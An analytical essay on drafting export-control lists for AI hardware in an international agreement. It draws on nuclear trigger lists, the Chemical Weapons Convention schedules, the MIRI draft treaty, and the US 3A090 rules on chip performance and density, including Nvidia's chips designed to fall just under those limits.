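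The entry for frequency changers in the same 2019 version, which the group has since revised, shows how narrow the wording is. A frequency changer sets the frequency of the current that drives a motor. In the simplest motor of the relevant kind the shaft turns once per cycle, so

revolutions per minute = 60 × frequency in hertz

and a supply at 600 hertz turns it 36,000 times a minute. Mains current at 50 hertz would turn it 3,000 times, which is much too slow for a centrifuge. The entry covers a frequency changer that can drive a motor if it has a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, operates at 600 hertz or more, and controls the frequency to better than 0.2 percent. A unit that somebody especially designed for gas centrifuges belongs in Part 1 instead.

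The drafters also considered evasion. Software may limit a drive to less than its hardware can do, so the list covers software and encryption keys that would bring an unlisted drive up to the entry's figures. If a seller ships the drive inside a machine tool, the entry can still apply if the drive would meet the figures once removed and is the principal element of the shipment, judged by factors such as quantity, value and know-how.

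### What each test catches and misses

A design test catches purpose-built equipment whatever its performance, including equipment invented after the list was written, but it misses general-purpose goods that can do the same job. Part 2 covers electromagnetic isotope separators with a total ion beam of 50 milliamperes or more, even if they can also enrich the stable isotopes that hospitals and laboratories use. According to a note, a machine that can separate isotopes of lead one mass unit apart can necessarily enrich uranium, whose isotopes are three units apart, whatever the machine was designed for.

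Customs officers can rarely apply a design test on their own, because the evidence is in the maker's drawings and contracts and they need an engineer to read it.

A performance test seems better suited to a border, since anyone with the right instruments can repeat a measurement, but the measurement can be demanding. Part 2 covers a lathe if it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometres along any straight axis and can machine parts more than 35 millimetres across. To check this, an engineer must keep the lathe and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand, and the equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the lathe should be. This can't be done in a customs shed, so the IAEA text lets a builder measure five machines of a model and declare the average for each axis, if the national authorities accept it. The customs officer then needs only the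 model number and the declaration. A builder whose lathe falls just outside the control, at up to 8 micrometres, should reaffirm the figure every eighteen months.

A performance test misses a lathe that its builder has tuned to 6.1 micrometres, just outside the limit. The figures in such a test also go out of date. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended the specifications for machine tools because of developments in technology, according to an earlier IAEA circular. More recently, they changed the temperature range for turboexpanders, which chill gas in heavy water production, to match the machines' operating temperatures (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

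Names work well for substances. Part 2 names helium-3, tritium, chlorine trifluoride and 21 radionuclides, with exemptions for small amounts, such as products holding less than a gram of helium-3. A laboratory can identify a gas even if a smuggler has mislabelled the cylinder. Where a name alone would cover too much, the drafters add a measurement. Part 2 covers zirconium with a low hafnium content, as metal, alloy, compound or scrap, apart from thin foil. The Zangger Committee's current list, in the IAEA circular of November 2025, covers zirconium tubes only if they are especially designed or prepared to hold reactor fuel, and only above 10 kilograms. Plain ingots of low-hafnium zirconium therefore fall under Part 2 but not under the Zangger entry.

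A control that lists equipment by name is easy to apply, because an officer can match an invoice against a list of models in a minute. It is also easy to evade, because a maker can change the model number almost as fast. The entry for frequency changers includes a note with eight descriptions under which firms sell them, from "AC Power Supplies" to "Variable Speed Drives", but only as a guide.

Intended use is the only test that can distinguish between two identical shipments. The Zangger Committee's entries for graphite and heavy water depend on it, and so do the licensing rules of Part 2. The supplier should get a statement from the end-user saying how and where the items will be used, and an assurance against nuclear explosive or unsafeguarded use. Officials should ask whether the equipment suits the stated purpose and whether that purpose suits the buyer. These checks catch a careless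 buyer, such as a dairy that orders a centrifugal balancing machine, but miss a competent liar. They also require intelligence about the buyer, which a licensing office may have but an officer looking at a crate almost never does.

Some of the better entries combine tests. Part 2 covers large superconducting magnets by field strength, shape and uniformity, but exempts those specially designed for medical imaging systems and exported as part of one. The maker has to prove that a magnet qualifies for the exemption, which seems sensible because the maker holds the evidence of what it was designed for.

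### The missing material

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" has a clear meaning in the NPT only because the treaty goes on to name a purpose. The equipment must be for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which is a short list of isotopes. Many of the specifications in Part 2 also depend on the properties of uranium. Mass spectrometers qualify only if they can measure ions of at least 230 atomic mass units, because uranium atoms weigh about 235 to 238. Valves qualify only if they are made of or lined with metals such as nickel and aluminium, which resist the corrosive uranium gas inside an enrichment plant. These properties of uranium stay the same even as engineers build better equipment, so specifications based on them can stay right for decades.

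AI has no equivalent of nuclear material. A chip that trains a dangerous system multiplies and adds numbers, as it would for a weather forecast or a video game. A drafter who writes "especially designed for" therefore has to decide which use to name.

One candidate is "frontier training", meaning the production of the most capable AI systems. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues measures this by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as an "available proxy". Plutonium is a much better basis for limits, since a bomb needs the material itself, while computation is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues expect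 systems trained with 10^24 operations to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve.

The count also describes a project rather than a chip. By their arithmetic, 16 of Nvidia's H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. A single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24, so no one could sensibly say that Nvidia designed that one chip for the job.

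This objection is weaker than it looks, because the nuclear drafters faced it too. According to Part 2, a single ion source of 50 milliamperes can separate no more than 3 grams of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, separating the roughly 25 kilograms needed for a weapon would take more than 8,000 years. The drafters listed such separators anyway, since a buyer can order many. An AI list can include single accelerators for the same reason.

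The moving frontier is harder to deal with because a chip's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, while the meaning of "frontier" changes every few months. The same chip could meet the test one year and fail it the next. A designer can also easily get around the phrase by truthfully saying that a chip is for running finished models, even though the buyer can still train models on it.

"Large-scale computing" is easier to measure. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips in one place, to chips networked to work together, and to machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second in total. But it also covers people who don't work on AI. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" among their examples, and many supercomputers model the climate or simulate physics. They chose 16 partly because individuals rarely own that many H100s, which together cost about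 $500,000 in mid-2025, and partly because smaller clusters would be very difficult to find. They add that the limit might have to drop to eight. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on chip prices and on how well small clusters can be detected, both of which change.

An AI list will therefore have to rely more on performance than the nuclear lists do, and its figures will be harder to justify. Negotiators who disagree about whether 600 hertz is the right limit for a centrifuge drive can check it against a centrifuge, but they have nothing comparable for a limit on computing operations.

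### Four AI items under the four tests

The table applies the tests to a data centre accelerator, a gaming card, a stack of HBM and an EUV lithography scanner.

| Item | Design for AI | Measured performance | Name | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre accelerator | Clearly meets it | Exceeds any likely limit | Works until the next model | The same chip trains and runs models |
| Gaming card | Fails | Depends on the limit | Many models, often replaced | Depends on the buyer |
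| HBM stack | Unclear | Bandwidth and capacity are measurable | Works while the industry keeps the name | Almost always AI |
| EUV scanner | Fails | Wavelength and resolution are measurable | Works well, with one maker | Buyer can change it after delivery |

Gaming cards are designed to draw images, but recent ones can also do AI work because they contain units for multiplying matrices. If one card does a third of the work of an H100, 48 of them would match the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, although their slower connections and smaller memory would make them a poor substitute for H100s in training. A performance limit low enough to cover the card would put millions of ordinary customers under an export rule. The clause on repurposed hardware in the MIRI definition of AI chips could cover such cases. It adds a capability test to a design test, and the annex would have to set a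 figure for the capability test. The annex should also judge a card by what the hardware can do once somebody removes a software limit, following the approach in the entry for frequency changers.

A test based on what a chip is designed for could miss high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, but it stores numbers and does no arithmetic, so a lawyer could argue that a stack on its own is not a chip "designed primarily for AI computations". Giving HBM its own entry would avoid that argument. The nuclear suppliers had a similar problem with parts and never quite solved it. In their 2007 guidelines, they promised to keep seeking "a workable definition for component parts", and the promise still appears in the 2019 dual-use list.

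A design test does not work for the scanner, because the same machine prints phone processors and accelerator dies, and its maker designs it for both. The MIRI draft instead covers equipment "used to" fabricate AI chips, but it is unclear whether that includes a scanner on its way to a maker of phone chips, since it is not yet printing accelerators. The factory could switch to accelerators a year later without anything crossing a border. Because ASML is the only maker and sells so few of these machines, a list of its models, backed by a measured property in case a competitor appears, would work better than any statement about purpose.

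### Why a design test may still be worth keeping

Scher and colleagues write that today's AI chips are easy to tell from, say, smartphone chips, because they have a large amount of HBM and specialised units for multiplying matrices. However, they see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they note that the outside of a chip reveals little about its function. Most chips are clearly one or the other, but those in between are hard to classify, and there may be more of them as designs change.

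The best argument for a design test is that makers can design products to fall just below a numerical limit. If the limit is 100, a firm can build a chip for AI customers that scores 99, and buyers can order more of them. Under a design test that chip is still an AI chip, and the effort to keep it at 99 is evidence of its purpose. A design test can also cover a processor that works on a new principle, perhaps using light, for which existing performance units make little sense. The NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" has lasted since 1968, through several enrichment methods that its negotiators did not describe.

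Evidence of design may also be easier to get for chips than for valves. A handful of firms design the leading accelerators, write software for them, publish their specifications and sell them to data centres, so a regulator would have plenty of evidence to draw on. It would need to rule only once for each model, much as a machine tool builder declares one accuracy figure for each model, and could then publish the model numbers. Customs officers would work from that list and would not have to judge the designer's purpose themselves.

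However, a maker of general-purpose graphics processors can reasonably say that it designed them for many kinds of computing, and the word "primarily" could lead to years of argument over percentages. Regulators relying on a design test alone would probably lose that argument for some of the chips that matter most. The test would work better as a backstop to a performance limit, used to catch chips designed to fall just below the limit and to exempt gaming cards that come to exceed it.

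The MIRI draft already contains part of such an arrangement. It treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it defines as chips made with a manufacturing process of the 28-nanometre generation or better. A chip that falls outside the design test would therefore still be subject to the draft's restrictions on sales to states outside the agreement. But it could be transferred freely within the agreement, so the annex would also need a performance figure for AI chips.

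## Deciding which AI items to list and what duty each carries

Once drafters have settled on a test, they still have to decide what rules apply to sales of the items that meet it. The nuclear suppliers require safeguards in the receiving state for trigger list goods, and a judgement about the buyer for dual-use goods. The draft by Scher and colleagues has more classes. A chipmaking machine may need the consent of both the United States and China for its sale, or no permission at all, depending on its class.

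### Four definitions and the gaps in them

Article II of the draft defines four classes of hardware.

| Class | What it covers | What the draft leaves to an annex |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chips | Chips made on a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one | Nothing |
| AI chips | Advanced chips designed primarily for AI, and possibly others that owners can repurpose for it | A more precise definition |
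| AI hardware | All computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking, power supplies and cooling | Nothing |
| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips | A more complete list |

Later articles leave more to annexes. Article VI governs production and trade. Its annexes would have to define "AI chip production facilities" and "relevant hardware", define AI chips more precisely, describe the monitoring methods, and specify which production steps inspectors watch. The text currently lists those steps as the fabrication of memory and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Article IV leaves out the details of monitoring a training run, Article V leaves out the approved ways of destroying a chip, and Article VII leaves out the support that parties owe to research on verification.

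The definitions with no annex note need work too. "28 nanometres" is the name of a generation of manufacturing processes, so an inspector can't check it by measuring one length on a chip. Article VI also restricts equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but Article II doesn't define these chips.

"AI hardware" is a very broad class that includes cooling units, but Article VI puts no condition on selling it, so a cooling unit can cross a border freely. The class matters inside data centres, where operators must switch off AI hardware under Article VII if inspectors can't get enough assurance that it is not doing prohibited work.

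### What Article VI asks of a seller

Paragraph 4 forbids parties to sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the Coalition Technical Body (the draft's tracking agency) authorises and tracks the transfer. It then uses two terms from export licensing. A presumption of approval means officials grant a request unless they find a reason to refuse, and a presumption of denial means they refuse unless they find a reason to make an exception.

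Transfers of AI chips within or between parties get a presumption of approval. The seller would still have to wait, because Article V requires 14 days' notice and gives inspectors the chance to watch the transfer.

Equipment for making AI chips gets no such presumption, even when buyer and seller are in the same country. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each transfer by consensus after assessing whether the receiving party might divert the machine or leave the agreement. Either country could therefore block the sale of a lithography tool to a factory in the other. If the buyer is outside the agreement, a presumption of denial applies to both chips and equipment.

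Paragraphs 5 and 6 cover other advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Parties may trade these among themselves without restriction under Article VI. Sales to non-parties need authorisation and tracking, with no presumption of approval or denial.

Paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips produced each year, so that no party can stockpile chips and then leave. The cap should allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The draft gives no figure, but by a rough calculation, a cap near the replacement rate would cut production by more than four-fifths. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If chips last five years, owners would need about 3 million a year to replace them. Companies shipped roughly 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of about 18 million a year.

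The equipment rules conflict. Selling a lithography scanner requires the consensus of the Council if the scanner counts as AI equipment, but requires nothing if it counts as equipment for other advanced chips and the buyer is in a party state. A seller would prefer the second classification. The annex therefore has to classify a machine by what it can make, and state that the stricter rule applies when both descriptions fit.

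The presumption of denial also creates a problem for Taiwan, because it covers non-party states and any "entities outside a Party State". China is unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party, so a literal reading would cut TSMC off from new machines. Scher and colleagues suggest copying nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Article VI would need a sentence that treats a territory with a similar arrangement as a party.

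### Is equipment really more dangerous than chips?

Scher and colleagues argue that equipment needs the stricter rule because equipment stays useful for longer. AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. They worry especially about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

In the long run this is clearly right. Suppose two countries each add a million accelerators a year, one by importing them and the other by making them. If chips last four years, each country ends up with a stock of four million. If both then leave the agreement and lose their imports, the importer's stock falls to zero within four years, while the manufacturer can maintain its four million for as long as its factories keep running.

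But the worst danger might come within weeks of a withdrawal, because a country that left with a large stock of chips could train a dangerous system long before a new factory had shipped anything. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would need about three hours, and could finish a run a hundred times larger in twelve days.

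The draft partly addresses this. According to MIRI's summary, a state must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and during that time the other parties may take steps to ensure that it doesn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. But a government planning to build superintelligence quickly might not give notice.

Chips are also easier to hide than factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well controls would hold up as dangerous training comes to need less hardware. They judge that plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. Secret plants may become feasible later, but even then they would be easier to find than clusters of chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to conceal it, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. On this evidence, a government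 should worry more about losing track of a truckload of AI chips than of one lithography scanner. Koopmanschap and Barten still favour tracking equipment, since it would make secret plants harder to build.

A more practical reason for reviewing equipment sales individually is that a council could examine each sale of an EUV machine but not the sales of millions of accelerators. This doesn't apply to every machine in the draft's class, which also includes etching, deposition and test equipment from many makers. The Council would be better off reviewing only the scarce tools that a new producer could not replace, and leaving the rest to the Coalition Technical Body.

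### How the chemical treaty grades its duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more developed model of graded duties. It sorts chemicals into three schedules based on both how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them.

Under the *Annex on Chemicals*, published by OPCW, the organisation that administers the treaty, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 if it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon. It can also qualify if it has a high potential for prohibited use, for instance because its structure and properties closely resemble those of an agent already listed. The UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, as having little or no permitted use.

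Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are toxic enough to serve as weapons or that are important for making other listed chemicals, for example as an ingredient in the final stage of production. According to the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), another criterion is that industry does not make the chemical in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks, is on this schedule.

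The Schedule 3 criteria look similar to those for Schedule 1. They begin with past production or use as a weapon, according to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, a copy of the treaty text from India's national authority. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers use it in huge amounts.

The duties follow the same logic. A party may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another party, which may not pass it on to a third state, according to WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The purpose must be research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and the total may not exceed one tonne. Production for these purposes mostly has to take place at a single small facility in each country. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of those above 5 litres may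 not exceed 500 litres, according to NACWC. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it.

Inspectors may visit a site once its plants handle more than a set quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical. Since 2000, parties to the treaty have also had to refuse sales of these chemicals to states outside it. Schedule 3 chemicals may go to those states with an end-use certificate. A site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare this in advance, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

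No AI item fits the criteria for Schedule 1, because the chips best suited to dangerous training are also the ones customers most want for permitted work. Negotiators could ban sarin at almost no cost to industry, but banning accelerators would end most commercial AI. HBM looks more like a Schedule 2 precursor because it is added late in production and has few other uses, although companies make it in large commercial quantities. If drafters followed the chemical criteria closely, chips and HBM would both carry the light duties of Schedule 3, which seem too weak for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the risk. Drafters can still weigh danger against ordinary use, but they will have to place heavy duties on some widely used commercial goods.

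The treaty's approach to versatile factories is easier to apply to AI. Plants that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals must also be declared and opened to inspection. The UK government explains that this is because they could make so many different things. An AI agreement could similarly require inspections of any factory able to make accelerators, even if all its current orders are for phone chips. Article VI would already provide for monitoring of facilities "potentially producing AI chips".

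### What other AI proposals list

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the MIRI draft with the same definitions of hardware. It also excludes equipment from the presumption of approval, but it doesn't require the Executive Council's consensus for each sale, and it has no production cap. The later version gives the United States and China much more control over who can build factories.

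Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. Seven would create a registry of where chips are, and six would track chip production. Only three would apply export controls to AI chips, two to chipmaking equipment, and one, the MIRI draft, to other advanced chips. The two with equipment controls are the MIRI draft and a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote and which also includes production caps. Three of the proposals without export controls deal with verification rather than a complete agreement, so the omission probably isn't a rejection of such controls.

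Two of the more complete proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, mainly regulate computing capacity. They would require licences above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second respectively, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s by the MIRI draft's conversion. Both include a registry of chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten found no export controls on chips or equipment in either. Leaving out equipment controls avoids the work of listing equipment, but it also lets a country buy the machines and make chips that never enter the registry.

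The proposal closest to Article III.2 is the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Parties would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Both qualifiers would need definitions. "Large quantities" needs a figure and a time period, or buyers will split their orders to stay under the limit, as graphite buyers could. "State-of-the-art" is a worse qualifier, because a chip would stop qualifying when a better one appeared, even though it would be just as capable as before.

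### What a listing should set off

A nuclear supplier checks that safeguards apply to the material. For AI goods, drafters can choose among tracking items, declaring their locations, monitoring their use and refusing to supply them. Most items will need more than one of these measures.

An export licence does not accomplish much by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the US controls on AI chips depend on officials being able to verify how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities.

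Tracking works best for new goods, which come from a handful of factories, while tracking chips already sold depends on their owners coming forward. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 percent, but it had looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for after further work. The MIRI draft would therefore have each party register its larger clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days, giving location, chip type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

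Inspectors can't learn what chips are computing from their declared location alone. Monitoring how the chips are used comes closest to safeguards because it checks the activity the agreement restricts. The draft's methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. These methods are intrusive. Companies would worry about trade secrets and armed forces about military secrets, so the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

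Listing a chip could also put a duty on its manufacturer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes mechanisms inside chips that could enforce agreed rules. Governments could require them in every chip above a performance threshold, or only in chips for certain users and uses. The paper leaves open where the threshold should lie and whether consumer graphics chips need an exemption. Chips already in use lack these mechanisms, so for some years this duty could supplement inspections but not replace them.

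The duty to refuse a sale applies to buyers that will not accept monitoring. The Secure Chips Agreement and the MIRI draft differ on whether a government can qualify to buy chips without joining. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, it only has to comply with safeguards, much as a state outside the NPT can buy a reactor if it accepts safeguards on the material. The MIRI draft presumes denial for every non-party, partly because Scher and colleagues want access to chips to be an incentive to join. This rule is also better justified for chips than it would be for nuclear exports, because an outsider that accepted monitoring of its chips would still be free to do the algorithm research that the draft prohibits, and that research could eventually make the monitored chips unnecessary.

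### The burden on ordinary computing

One objection is that these classes cover far too much. Chips at 28 nanometres or finer include the processors in nearly all recent phones and computers, and many in cars and network equipment. A phone maker selling to a country outside the agreement could need permission for every shipment, since the draft does not specify whether selling a phone counts as transferring the chip inside it. Most advanced logic dies go into products other than AI chips, so strict rules for the equipment that makes these dies would mostly affect ordinary computing.

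Scher and colleagues reply that the side effects would be relatively small, because officials can easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips and parties may trade other chips freely among themselves. Individuals would rarely reach the monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. According to MIRI's summary, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

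This reply is convincing for consumers in party states. It is less so for universities, since MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and many such labs would have to accept inspectors or relocate their machines. The reply doesn't answer the objection for equipment makers or for customers in non-party states. An annex could help both groups by giving finished consumer goods a standing authorisation and reserving the Council's review for a short list of tools. The duties below keep most of the MIRI draft's rules with those changes, and add separate duties for chip components and factories.

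| Item class | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Track from production; declare and monitor larger clusters; presume denial to non-parties | They do the training, but also a great deal of permitted work |
| HBM and unpackaged AI logic dies | Track to the packaging plant; presume denial to non-parties | A buyer could assemble accelerators from them |
| Scarce tools such as EUV scanners | Council approval for each sale; declared location; presume denial to non-parties | Few sales to review, and each tool makes chips for years |
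| Other tools able to make AI chips | Technical Body approves and tracks sales; presume denial to non-parties | Many also serve ordinary chipmaking |
| Factories able to make AI chips | Declaration and inspection, whatever they currently make | They can switch products without importing anything |
| Other advanced chips | Free among parties; standing authorisation for consumer goods sold to non-parties, case-by-case approval for the rest | Most go into phones, computers and cars |
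| Networking, power and cooling equipment | No duty on sale; inspectors record it at declared sites | Ordinary goods that are of little use for AI without the chips |

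## Writing the entry for accelerators

Officials can't apply a duty on AI chips until someone decides which chips count as AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has had a working definition in entry 3A090 of the export control list kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has rewritten the entry several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips for China that fell just outside it.

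### From a datasheet to one number

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Chipmakers count each such step as two operations. The US entry scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Nvidia's H100 can perform 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Datasheets usually include the doubling, so an official can take the advertised 990 trillion operations per second and multiply 990 by 16.

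The formula includes the bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice as many as at 16 bits, so multiplying by the bit length gives 15,840 in both cases. A limit on operations per second alone would have given the same chip two scores, and its maker would have preferred the lower one.

Different formats don't always give the same TPP. The rack version of Nvidia's B300 performs about 5 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, but about 15 quadrillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000. The highest score counts, even if the customer never uses that format.

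BIS also had to decide which bit length to use, because a chip often multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits for accuracy. The technical notes in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined the bit length as the largest of any input or output, so on a literal reading the H100 could score 31,680. Companies complained that there were several ways to do the calculation. Under BIS's rule of the same name, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication counts.

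Many datasheets also list a much higher "sparse" speed. If a matrix has enough zeros in the right places, the chip can skip multiplying by them, and Nvidia claims double the speed for the H100 when two of every four values are zero. The US entry counts only the speed on dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. This seems right, because a sparse figure depends on how many zeros the maker assumes, and makers could assume different amounts.

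TPP is a theoretical peak, which BIS takes from the highest value in the maker's literature, so an official can calculate it without testing the chip. But TPP does not measure how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and in practice these speeds often limit how fast a model runs.

### What counts as chip area

A buyer who can't get one large chip may buy several small ones. To deal with this, BIS added a measure called performance density in 2023:

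performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is its TPP of 15,840 divided by 814, or about 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,168, but the density would still be about 19.5. A limit on density therefore covers small chips made with the same technology as large ones.

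The applicable area includes every logic die in the chip that uses "non-planar" transistors. These have a channel that stands up from the silicon surface, and foundries use them in processes from about the 16-nanometre generation onward. The area excludes memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors. Otherwise, a maker could cheaply lower the density by adding a die with flat transistors to the package.

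The definition leaves density undefined for a chip made entirely with flat transistors, because the chip's applicable area is zero. This probably matters little in practice, since it would be hard to give such a chip a high TPP, but a treaty annex should specify how to treat it.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The original entry covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800, calculated as bit length times trillions of operations per second, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connections to ordinary working memory didn't count toward the data rate. The drafters presumably included the data-rate requirement because training a large model means dividing the work among many chips that constantly exchange results.

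The entry also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the transfer rate, so limiting a chip's rate in software did not exempt it. It had separate paragraphs for analog processors and for units that work with light. The 2023 version dropped those paragraphs and covers chips with "digital processing units", which seems to leave out a purely analog accelerator. BIS made the calculation much simpler but gave up some protection against new kinds of hardware.

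In October 2023 BIS removed the transfer-rate test and put these tiers in its place:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph (a) covers the chips that worried BIS most, and paragraph (b) covers weaker chips that a rich enough buyer could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter could ship the weaker chips under a licence exception, which for China meant notifying BIS and waiting 25 days to learn whether it objected.

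BIS probably based the upper limits on Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100. The A100's TPP of 4,992 and density of about 6.0 are both slightly above those limits.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside the entry if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, which exempts most gaming chips. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is inside the entry, but its exporter could use the same licence exception. The US entry uses a performance limit to decide most cases and a test of design and marketing to exempt consumer goods. The test includes marketing because a maker could otherwise sell a "gaming" chip to data centres and claim that it was designed for gaming.

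The floor of 1,600 leaves some room for evasion. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten chips instead of five, each would have a TPP of 1,584 and would fall outside the entry whatever its density. A buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

### Chips made to fit under the limit

Nvidia's products for China show how quickly a manufacturer can respond to a numerical limit. The table lists the company's published specifications and densities calculated from the die area.

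| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Limit it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | None |
| H800 | About 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 (2023) |

The A800 appeared in November 2022, a month after the first rule. It was an A100 with slower links, and Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800, an H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Both chips kept all of the speed that TPP measures. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent large-scale training.

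By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The rule names no product, but it dropped the transfer-rate test, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control.

Nvidia used a gap between the new tiers for its next China chip, the H20. A data centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 avoids the controls if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of advanced silicon. Lithography tools can print a single die of up to about 858 square millimetres, so one very large die can meet both limits if much of its computing power is disabled. The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and has a TPP 32 points under the limit. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 would need 3,000 square millimetres to avoid the controls, or about four dies of the largest size.

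The density rule made this expensive, because Nvidia had to use a whole H100 die to deliver about 15 percent of an H100's TPP. But the company kept the fast links, which no longer counted, and gave the H20 memory that delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Writing out a model's answer word by word depends heavily on memory speed, so an H20 can match or beat an H100 at that work. The 2023 limits restricted training much more than the use of finished models.

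In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The notice applied only to Nvidia, and BIS did not change the tiers of 3A090. In July the administration changed course and said it would grant the licences.

Gaming cards went through the same process on a smaller scale. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, over the 4,800 limit. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

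None of this was illegal. The regulator's difficulty was that each correction took a year or more, while the A800 took about a month.

### The entry since 2025

BIS has since changed who must prove a chip's status and how officials review licence applications, but it has kept the performance tiers the same.

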